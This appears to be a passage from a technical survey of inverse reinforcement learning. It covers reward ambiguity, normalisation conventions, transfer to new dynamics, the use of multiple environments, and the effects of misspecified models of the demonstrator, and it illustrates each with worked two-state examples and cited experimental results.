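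### A false anchor

In the two-state world, the true reward for "stay" is 0 in A and 1 in B, so it is a poor anchor even though it means doing nothing. The table shows the reward that each of four conventions produces from the same demonstrator, and where an agent optimising that reward goes after the buttons swap effects.

| Convention | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | Heads for after the swap |
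|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" earns 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | A |
| "go" earns 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | A |
| The buttons average 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | A |
| "stay" earns 0 in A and 1 in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |

All four rewards reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly in the source, but only the true convention leads to the right state after the swap. When the convention sets the reward for "stay" to 0, the learned reward for pressing "go" in A is 9, and after the swap that action keeps the agent in A.

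The damage follows a simple rule. Let e(s) be the error in the convention, meaning the true average reward under μ minus g(s). Putting a shaped reward into the convention's equation gives

Φ(s) = e(s) + γ Σ_a μ(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

The potential Φ is therefore the discounted total of the errors an agent incurs by following μ. In the example, the error is 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that always stays in B incurs an error of 1 at every step, so the potential of B is 10. If the error is the same in every state, the potential is too, and the convention only adds a constant to the reward. So an anchor's reward doesn't need to be exactly zero, but it does need to differ from the assumed reward by the same amount in every state.

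Sometimes data can supply g. A hospital might have one set of records showing which treatments doctors chose and another showing how patients fared, but not how they were treated. If the same kind of doctor produced both, the average outcome in each state estimates the reward under the doctors' own policy, so μ can be that policy and g the average outcome. In the two-state world, the averages would be 0 in A and 1 in B, which recovers the true reward. In the 2025 paper's simulation with 20 actions, 5,000 trajectories of such outcomes reduced GenPQR's error to 0.21, compared with 0.44 with a correct anchor. Using only 100 trajectories made no clear difference. This method requires some observed rewards, which IRL normally does not, but the records don't have to show which action led to which outcome.

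### Which answers depend on the convention

Some questions have the same answer under every convention. One is how much better one policy is than another in the source environment, for which even the log-policy was enough. Another is how the demonstrator will behave there after someone adds a known amount, such as a tax or bonus, to the reward. Two rewards that differ by shaping still differ by shaping after the same amount is added to both, so they lead to the same behavior.

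Economists call a question about a changed setting a counterfactual, and market entry is a standard example. A firm pays to enter a market, pays to operate each year, and recovers some scrap value when it leaves. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, showed that the firm's behaviour does not determine these three amounts separately. Analysts often set the scrap value to zero. If the true entry cost is 10, the annual cost 1, the scrap value 6 and the discount factor 0.9, an analyst who does this will estimate an entry cost of 4 and an annual cost of 1.6. These estimates fit the firm's behaviour perfectly, because they differ from the true amounts only by a potential of 6 for being in the market.

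| Change | True effect | Effect in the zero-scrap model |
|---|---|---|
| The government pays each entrant 1 | Entry costs 1 less | Entry costs 1 less |
| The government pays half of the entry cost | Entry costs 5 less | Entry costs 2 less |
| The discount falls to 0.8 | Delaying the sale by a year costs 1.2 instead of 0.6 | No change in this cost |
| One operating firm in ten must close each year without a sale | Each year's operation risks resale value worth 0.54 | No loss of resale value |

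Only the fixed payment has the same effect in both. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that a false normalisation can reverse the sign of a predicted effect. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied a much wider class of changes and showed that behaviour can determine the answer to a counterfactual even when it does not determine the reward.

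A change in dynamics is harmless if it moves probability only between states with the same potential. For example, suppose an analyst assumes the wrong scrap value and forecasts what firms will do if recessions become more frequent. The forecast is still correct as long as the true scrap value is the same in recessions and booms. If firms get less for their equipment in a recession, the forecast is wrong. So an analyst may not need to know the anchor's reward, but does need to know whether it varies across the states that the change affects.

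### Keeping every feasible reward

Another approach puts off the choice and estimates the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, describe it for a demonstrator who never errs. Every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a).

V can be any function of the state. The penalty ζ is zero for the demonstrator's actions and can be any non-negative number for the others.

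The learner has to estimate the set of feasible rewards from samples of the dynamics and the demonstrator's choices, which introduces error. Metelli and colleagues show that if an estimated reward is within ε of a feasible one for every state and action, optimal values in the target differ by at most ε/(1 − γ′), where γ′ is the target's discount. They bound the value lost by planning with the estimate at 2/(1 − γ′) times that difference. For an error of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, the bound on the loss is 2. A more direct argument gives 0.2, since each policy's value differs by at most 0.1 between the two rewards and the loss is a difference between the values of two policies.

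These bounds account for limited data. To handle ambiguity, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward feasible in the source is also feasible in the target. This is a very strong assumption, though they consider it unavoidable in their setting. One feasible reward gives 0 for the demonstrator's action and −1 for any other. Under any dynamics, the only optimal policy for that reward is the demonstrator's source policy. The assumption can therefore hold only if the demonstrator would act in the target exactly as in the source, in which case a perfect clone of the source policy would already be optimal in the target.

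In their experiment, a learned reward transferred even though this assumption failed. The environment was a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the centre that bounced the agent back 80% of the time in the source and 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the time in the targets. Cloning got worse as the target became less like the source, while the learned reward led to an optimal policy. But the rewards depended on the state alone, and the algorithm chose the feasible reward with the largest gap between the best action and the others. Those two choices probably explain the transfer better than the theorem does.

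More demonstrations cannot remove the need to choose among rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on its regret, and keeps the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set, but a constant reward always remains because it makes every policy optimal. Picking a reward at random from the feasible set is a poor rule. In Metelli and colleagues' tests on randomly generated environments, learning was slower with random selection than with maximum-margin, maximum-entropy and feature-matching rules.

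### The worst case

A cautious learner can choose the policy that does least badly whichever feasible reward is the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose this rule for reward learning in general. For planning in a target, it picks the policy π that attains

min over π of max over feasible r of [J*(r) − J(r, π)],

where J(r, π) is the value of π in the target under r, and J*(r) is the best possible value. The resulting number is a guarantee, because the true loss cannot exceed it if the true reward is in the set. If the learner has to output a reward instead of a policy, the safest one may lie outside the feasible set, and so may not even explain the demonstrations.

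The guarantee needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because without one the worst-case loss can be infinite. In the two-state world with the soft-optimal demonstrator, some rewards between −1 and 1 that fit the behaviour favour A after the swap, and others favour B almost equally strongly. The cautious policy presses the demonstrator's usual button 51% of the time, and its worst-case loss over all these rewards is 9.5. Under the true reward it loses 4.6, about half of the most it could have lost. If rewards can range from −10 to 10, the policy barely changes but the worst-case loss rises to 95. These results indicate that the demonstrations contain almost no usable information about this target.

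Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. In their example, Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the learner must use one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The rewards that fit this feedback put the difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner can't tell from this feedback which policy Alice prefers. A soft-optimal demonstrator's exact action probabilities would have determined the difference if the dynamics were the same, but Alice's feedback gives only inequalities.

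### The average

A less cautious learner can minimise its average loss over the feasible set. This is easier to compute because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the learner only has to plan with the average reward, or centroid of the set.

Averaging rewards requires choosing how to weight them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that weighting every reward between −1 and 1 equally, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, can make some demonstrator policies more likely than others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the values and advantages that a reward produces, and weight all rewards within those bounds equally. This makes all deterministic policies equally likely for an optimal demonstrator, and all policies that give every action at least a minimum probability equally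 likely for a soft-optimal one.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, the centroid is then the log-policy, up to scale and a constant. Each feasible reward is the log-policy plus a shaping term, and the set of potentials includes the negative of each potential, so the shaping terms cancel in the average. For a demonstrator who never errs, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in every state the demonstrator visits.

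So trying to be neutral about the reward leads back to copying actions. In the swapped two-state world, a learner that plans with this centroid heads for A every time and loses 9, compared with 4.6 for the cautious policy. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency on a ten-by-ten grid. In the target, they reversed the direction each arrow action moves the agent, and the resulting policies replayed the demonstrator's actions as far as possible. This is right only if the demonstrator cares about which arrow it presses rather than where it ends up.

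Lazzati and Metelli defend the centroid for cases where no other information is available, and do not claim that real rewards follow their weights. But those weights treat a potential and its negative as equally plausible around the log-policy. Someone who thinks people mostly want to be in certain states has no reason to accept that symmetry, and would do better with a prior that favours state-based rewards.

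The worst-case rule also depends on how well its limit on the rewards is chosen, but modest knowledge can be enough to choose a good one. If the buttons in the two-state world slip 5% of the time instead of swapping, every fitting reward between −9 and 9 sends the learner to B. The worst-case loss is then zero, so a learner who knows that the true reward lies in this range doesn't need a convention.

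## Learning one reward from several environments

A learner can narrow down the possible rewards by making assumptions about the reward's form or size. It can also use more demonstrations, provided they come from the same demonstrator under different dynamics or from other demonstrators who share its reward. This works because the dynamics determine which changes to the reward affect behaviour. A change is hidden in an environment if it doesn't affect what the demonstrator does there, and a change hidden in one environment is often visible in another.

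### Where the ambiguities overlap

In the two-state world, the rewards that fit the demonstrator differ only in an added constant and in d, the potential of B minus the potential of A. The true reward has d = 0.

Suppose the observer also watches the demonstrator after the swap. It still heads for B 71% of the time, so it presses its old buttons 29% of the time. The reward with d = 1, which favours those buttons wherever they lead, predicts that it would press them 71% of the time. Any reward that fits the original record predicts log-odds of 0.9(2d − 1) for the old buttons after the swap. The observed log-odds are −0.9, so d must be 0. Either record alone leaves d undetermined, but together they determine the reward up to a constant.

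The second environment can be informative even if the demonstrator cannot get what it wants there. If each button leads to A or B at random, the demonstrator presses both equally often, which shows that it has no preference between the buttons themselves. A reward that fits the original record predicts log-odds of 0.9d in this environment, so d must again be 0.

All this assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. Suppose one person wants to be in B and uses the original wiring, while another wants to be in A and uses the swapped wiring. Both press "go" in A and "stay" in B 71% of the time. A learner that assumes they share a reward will infer that both like pressing those buttons, though neither does.

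### The rank condition

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two discounts, can determine a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward up to a constant. The paper's condition on the environments is hard to check, however. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let T¹_a and T²_a be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discounts. Stack the blocks

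[ I − γ₁T¹_a , I − γ₂T²_a ]

for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

The left columns span the reward changes hidden in one environment, and the right columns span those hidden in the other. Each set of changes has |S| dimensions, one for each state's potential. Adding a constant to the reward is hidden in every environment, so the two sets share at least one dimension and the rank can't exceed 2|S| − 1. A lower rank means that some other change is hidden in both environments. For the original and swapped wirings of the two-state world, the rank is 3, which equals 2|S| − 1, so the pair passes the test. With three environments, a larger matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1, which is possible even if every pair of environments fails the two-environment test.

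If the dynamics stay the same and only the discount differs, the condition reduces to the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. The two-state world meets this condition, but the courtyard doesn't, because the agent can only walk clockwise or anticlockwise. Watching both a patient and an impatient demonstrator in the courtyard therefore leaves the reward as ambiguous as watching only one. The reward is easier to identify when it is written as a weighted sum of known features, and it gets easier with fewer features.

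Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. For a small investor, the overall level of the stock market is close to exogenous. Adding a bonus of 5 to the investor's reward for every day the market falls wouldn't change their trades, because they get the bonus whatever they do. Watching investors in other countries therefore wouldn't reveal whether the reward includes this bonus, even if those markets behave differently.

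This ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner can't influence the variable either. But if a large fund adopts the small investor's inferred reward and trades enough to move prices, a spurious bonus for falling prices could greatly affect its behavior. Many applications therefore don't need to identify the reward exactly. A reward will transfer to a particular target if every reward change that leaves behavior the same in all the source environments also leaves it the same in the target. Rolland and colleagues give a condition of this kind for two demonstrators and a third environment.

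### When a reward with the wrong sign nearly fits

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. Rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the transition matrices, so a rank computed from estimated matrices can be misleading. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example showing how badly a learner with finite data can do even when the condition holds.

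The example has two states, A and B, two buttons, a discount of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. As before, the true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. In the first source environment, every press leads to A with probability 0.75. In the second, every press leads to A with probability 0.25, except that pressing one of the buttons in A leads back to A with probability 0.25 + β. The candidate reward is the true one with its sign reversed, −1 in B and 0 in A.

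In the first environment, the buttons make no difference, so the demonstrator presses them at random, exactly as the candidate predicts. In the second, only the exceptional button matters. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but with β = 0.01, the demonstrator presses that button 49.8% of the time in A and the candidate predicts 50.2%. An observer would need about 50,000 presses in A for this difference to reach two standard errors.

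In the target, one button keeps the agent in A, and every other press leads to B, where the agent then stays. A learner with the candidate reward presses the button that keeps it in A 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the entropy bonus. (The paper's printed definition of the target puts the exceptional button in B, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 belongs to the version described here.)

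At β = 0, the same changes to the reward are hidden in both sources, even though one usually leads to A and the other to B, because the demonstrator can't affect where it goes in either. The important difference is between the sets of hidden changes, and the dynamics can differ a lot without affecting it.

### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with principal angles. The changes hidden in an environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or plane through the origin. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already used, and so on until no directions are left.

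The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is a hidden change in both. The second, θ₂, measures how close the environments are to sharing another hidden change. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. In the example above, it shrinks in proportion to β.

Their main theorem assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, or one with a similar regulariser, and requires every policy to visit every state for at least some minimum share of the time. Suppose that under the learned reward each of two demonstrators is at most ε̂ suboptimal in its own environment. Then the learned reward is ε-transferable to every possible transition law, with

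ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The constants η and σ link errors in the reward to losses in value. If two rewards are a distance x apart after removing shaping, optimising one loses between σx²/2 and x²/(2η) in value under the other.

The proof uses this link in both directions. Because each demonstrator is near-optimal, the error in the learned reward is close to a change hidden in that demonstrator's environment. If the two sets of hidden changes meet at a wide angle, the error can be close to both sets only if it is small, apart from a constant. A small error then causes only a small loss under any dynamics.

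The effect of the angle is easy to calculate in the two-state world. The table pairs the original wiring with several other environments.

| Other environment | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons slip 1% of the time | 0.6° | 40,000 |
| Buttons slip 5% of the time | 3° | 1,500 |
| Buttons act at random | 42° | 7.8 |
| Buttons swapped | 84° | 2.2 |

All four pairs satisfy the rank condition, but adding demonstrations with 1% slips gives a guarantee about 18,000 times weaker than adding demonstrations with swapped buttons.

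Another theorem covers transfer from a single environment P⁰ to a target P. If the demonstrator is at most ε̂ suboptimal under the learned reward in P⁰, the loss in P is at most

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between P⁰ and P, and D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards. Here a small angle helps, because the learner needs the changes hidden in the source to be almost hidden in the target too. This may seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny change in the dynamics can ruin a learned reward. The difference is D. Their theorem allows potentials of any size, and this one limits them.

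### How large the constants are

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the factor multiplying ε̂ in the two-environment theorem contains |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)) × exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount and τ is the temperature. This factor therefore grows exponentially as γ approaches 1 or τ approaches 0.

In the two-state world, with both wirings observed, equally likely starts, rewards between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the whole factor is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Using Tsallis entropy instead of Shannon entropy as the regulariser removes the exponential terms, but the factor is still about 4 × 10¹². In practice the task is much easier than these factors imply. After the wiring is swapped, the rewards with d = 0 and d = 1 predict probabilities of 29% and 71% for the same buttons, so a few dozen presses would tell the two rewards apart.

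The single-environment bound is also loose. With the same settings and a perfect fit, it guarantees a loss below 0.1 (where 1 is the reward for a step in B) only if the buttons slip less than about 0.12% of the time. But the earlier direct calculation showed that an optimising learner still goes to B under every fitting reward in this range when the buttons slip 5% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their constants as worst-case and leave improving them to future work.

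They also give an algorithm that finds a reward under which all the demonstrators are nearly optimal. It works like maximum-entropy IRL, except that each update sums the differences between the policies' and the demonstrators' behaviour across all the environments. The number of demonstrations they give as sufficient for each environment grows as 1/ε̂². It is about 16 million for two environments, four state-action pairs, an ε̂ of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure.

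They tested the algorithm on a six-by-six grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The probability of a push ranged from 1% to 100%. They drew ten random rewards, each with values of 1 or −1 on ten state-action pairs, and gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories from each demonstrator. The target environments were a grid with a constant south wind and a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before.

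Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in both targets, especially the grid with the changed actions. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random reward the algorithm started from. The results support the theory's prediction about angles, but the method needs many demonstrations even with 36 states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest using fewer reward parameters to reduce that number.

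### Choosing where to watch

When demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, an experimenter can choose the environments that will reveal the most about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed this for an experimenter who controls, for example, the layout of a maze. It found that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. An experimenter with a limited choice of environments can add them greedily, picking the one that reveals the most at each step, and this comes close to the best result possible with the same number of environments.

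In 2024 Buening and co-authors developed environment design, which searches for dynamics where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst and collects a demonstration there. Villin and colleagues report that it learned more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random choice did, but that it has no theoretical guarantees. It is also slow, because the number of planning problems it solves in each round grows with the number of rounds so far times the number of available environments.

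Villin and colleagues' method chooses the environment from which the learner can still learn the most about the reward. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward θ·φ(s, a), a weighted sum of known features. Each round, the learner picks dynamics from a finite set and receives one or more demonstrations under them.

The method measures what an environment P can teach with an information matrix H_P, the second derivative of the best soft value with respect to the weights. (The same matrix appears in the fast rates for a single environment.) For any direction v in the space of weights, vᵀH_P v measures how much behaviour in P changes when the weights move along v. If it is zero, the change is hidden and no number of demonstrations in P can reveal it. Adding up the matrices for all the rounds so far gives the accumulated information, H_k. The method has two phases:

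1. Warm-up: request demonstrations from each environment in turn. The information matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the learner needs a rough estimate before it can use them.
2. Active selection: estimate the information gain of every available environment, request a demonstration from the one with the largest gain, update the reward estimate and repeat.

The information gain is the greatest ratio of new to accumulated information in any direction:

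g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v).

Suppose a learner studying drivers has 100 units of information about their dislike of hills and 1 unit about their dislike of tolls. A demonstration in one city would add 5 units about hills and none about tolls, a relative gain of 5/100 = 0.05 for hills. A demonstration in a second city would add 1 unit about hills and 0.5 about tolls, a relative gain of 0.5/1 = 0.5 for tolls. The rule selects the second city, although it would add less information in total.

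This choice also targets environments where the learned reward might fail. Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss in any available environment is at most g_k(P) times a quantity that is the same for all of them, so the environment with the largest gain has the weakest guarantee.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in every available environment is at most of the order of

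d* d_U / (nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that at least one available environment reveals, and d* is an effective number of parameters. The rate holds if the warm-up takes up no more than half of the rounds and m is not too large. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps cycling through them all, the proven bound has that number in place of d_U. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee when there are more environments than directions to learn.

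For a target environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term proportional to the information the target would provide in directions that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations from the available environments don't reduce this bias.

The guarantee requires a very long warm-up. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, meeting the theorem's condition would take at least tens of millions of rounds, and they ran 100. They call the requirement conservative and spend a third of the rounds on warm-up. Their experiments therefore test the selection rule under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

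### Results on unseen dynamics

In the main experiment, each training set had ten deterministic environments with 20 states and five actions. The environments in "uniformly diverse" sets were meant to differ by similar amounts, and those in "arbitrarily diverse" sets by very different amounts. Every method learned from 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each and was then tested in 1,000 new environments with random transitions. Each score is the worst loss over a whole episode in any of those new environments, multiplied by 100, with standard errors over 20 runs.

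| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Active selection after warm-up | Chosen environments | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Environment design | Chosen environments | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | All ten | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
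| IRL | One environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| GAIL | One environment | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| RIME | Several environments | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

RIME is an imitation method that learns a single policy meant to work under varied dynamics. Like behavioural cloning, it used the same policy in every new environment, while the other methods used a learned reward to plan again in each one.

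With demonstrations from only one environment, behavioural cloning beat IRL on unseen dynamics, by 15.05 to 18.18 and by 20.01 to 24.36, even though the IRL learner could plan in each target environment. This contradicts the claim that a reward transfers better than a policy, but it fits the theory. One environment leaves part of the reward undetermined, and this algorithm leaves that part at its starting value of zero. Behavioural cloning amounts to another arbitrary choice, using the log-policy as the reward, and the demonstrations don't show which choice is better.

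In the uniformly diverse sets, using demonstrations from several environments in turn cut IRL's loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active selection reduced it only a little further, to 2.86. RIME reached 4.91 without a reward, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the variety of the demonstrations. The choice of environments mattered more in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where taking them in turn gave a loss of 19.59, barely better than the 20.01 from cloning from one environment, while active selection reached 12.63.

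Rewards learned from the uniformly diverse sets transferred much better than those learned from the arbitrarily diverse sets, even though the second principal angle averaged about 2° in the uniformly diverse sets and 33° in the arbitrarily diverse ones. The principal angles don't explain this gap. They compare only two environments at a time, and ten environments can jointly reveal a direction that is almost hidden in any two of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had warned that their bound may be loose for more than two environments.

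Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 seven-by-seven mazes, where the reward came from waiting at one of three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match the loss that taking turns reached with 100. Active selection often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells and moves available to it, as random pressing did in the two-state world.

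The warm-up made results worse in these experiments. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, spending a third of the rounds on it raised the loss in the training environments by about 15%. A variant that chose all the environments before seeing any demonstrations did nearly as well as active selection in the random environments, with a best score of 12.64 in the arbitrarily diverse sets. But in the mazes it did worse than simply rotating through the environments, so an observer who can't go back to the demonstrator between rounds may do better with rotation.

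All of these environments were small enough to list every state, and the simulated demonstrators were exactly soft-optimal, at a temperature given to the learner. The learner also had a good enough model of the dynamics to compute a policy for every environment it used. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work and suggest applying the selection rule to the last layer of a neural network. Neural methods can already train on several variants of a task, but without these guarantees.

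## When the demonstrator is described wrongly

Unlike those simulated demonstrators, real people make systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random errors cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

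### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Let g be the rule that actually turns the demonstrator's reward R into a policy, and let f be the rule the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner returns some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is misspecified if it differs from g, and it is robust to that misspecification if every such R̂ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. The full definition of robustness also requires that f can produce every policy g produces, and that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct.

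Within one environment, two rewards can be equivalent because they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, because they rank all policies the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these results for the three standard models. In the Boltzmann model, which is from Bayesian IRL, the demonstrator errs at random but plans as if it will make no more errors.

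| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal (maximum causal entropy) | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | Wrong temperature |

A model of the demonstrator has room for error only if behaviour carries more information than the learner needs. Under the Boltzmann model, action probabilities show how much worse each action is than the best one, but the learner only needs to know which action is best to find the optimal policy. The always-optimal model has no room for error because it uses behaviour only to identify which actions are optimal.

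Suppose a demonstrator presses the wrong button 10% of the time in every state, however much reward the mistake loses. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will identify the right button in every state, but it will infer that all the mistakes are equally bad. If one mistake really loses 100 units of reward and another loses 0.1, the learner will make bad trade-offs when a new environment forces it to risk one or the other.

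Confusing the two noisy models can be worse. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single option worth 1, and another to a room with three options worth 0.5 each. At temperature 1 and without discounting, the second room has a soft value of 0.5 + log 3, or about 1.6, so a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses it 65% of the time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer that the second room has the better option.

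### A wrong discount, wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong policy

If actions affect what happens next, none of the three models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount. None is robust to wrong dynamics either, if the reward may depend on the next state. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. No guarantee can keep the error below 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale of how differently two rewards rank policies. The proof builds on the same ambiguity that rules out guaranteed transfer. Two rewards with opposite rankings can produce the same data, so the learned reward must be far from at least one of them.

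Suppose a worker can take a course that is unpleasant this week and brings a bonus worth 100 next week. The unpleasantness is worth −75 and the worker's weekly discount is 0.8, so the course is worth −75 + 0.8 × 100 = 5. An observer knows the bonus and works out the total of 5 from how often the worker enrols, but assumes a discount of 0.9. The observer therefore puts the unpleasantness at 5 − 0.9 × 100 = −85. A learner that plans with this estimate and the correct discount of 0.8 values the course at −85 + 0.8 × 100 = −5 and skips it. If the learner plans with 0.9 instead, the two errors cancel and it enrols.

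With a bonus of 1,000, mistaking a discount of 0.89 for 0.9 has the same effect. The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it allows arbitrarily large rewards to offset each other.

Some people make choices that no constant discount factor can explain. Shah and colleagues describe a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later choose $100 that day over $110 the next. The first choice requires a daily discount factor above 0.909, and the second requires one below it.

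Small errors in the observed policy can also matter, even when the model is right. In the two-state world, a demonstrator with temperature 1 goes to B 50.2% of the time if they value B at 0.01 more than A, and 49.8% of the time if they value it at 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness. The weakness remains even if the reward is required to be large, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

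### Wants and mistakes

Behaviour alone cannot separate a demonstrator's mistakes from their reward, which limits the natural response of inferring both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy π = p(R) exactly and has to recover p and R.

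The policy π puts no restriction on the reward, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Without further assumptions, whatever policy a learner chooses, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. In the two-state world, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, this means a regret of at least 10 out of a possible 20.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three unhelpful explanations turn out to be almost as simple as any explanation can be:

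- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that second reward and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these from π. Conversely, for any explanation (p, R), running the planner on the reward produces π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the description of π. The true explanation can also be negated to describe a person who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The negated version needs only two extra minus signs and predicts the same behaviour in every environment. Demonstrations under varied dynamics therefore cannot rule it out, although they can resolve the ambiguity between rewards when the planner is known.

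The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the three above, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Even without this conjecture, the mirror image shows that simplicity alone cannot identify the true explanation.

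### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. An algorithm could use such assumptions too.

The most common assumption about the demonstrator is that people are roughly rational. This rules out the mirror image, in which the person achieves the worst possible result. It does not rule out a reward of zero or a reward for each observed action, because π is optimal for both. If we also assume the person is soft-optimal, purposeful behaviour counts against a reward of zero, because a soft-optimal person with no preferences would act at random. If the person acts differently under different dynamics, a fixed reward for particular actions no longer fits.

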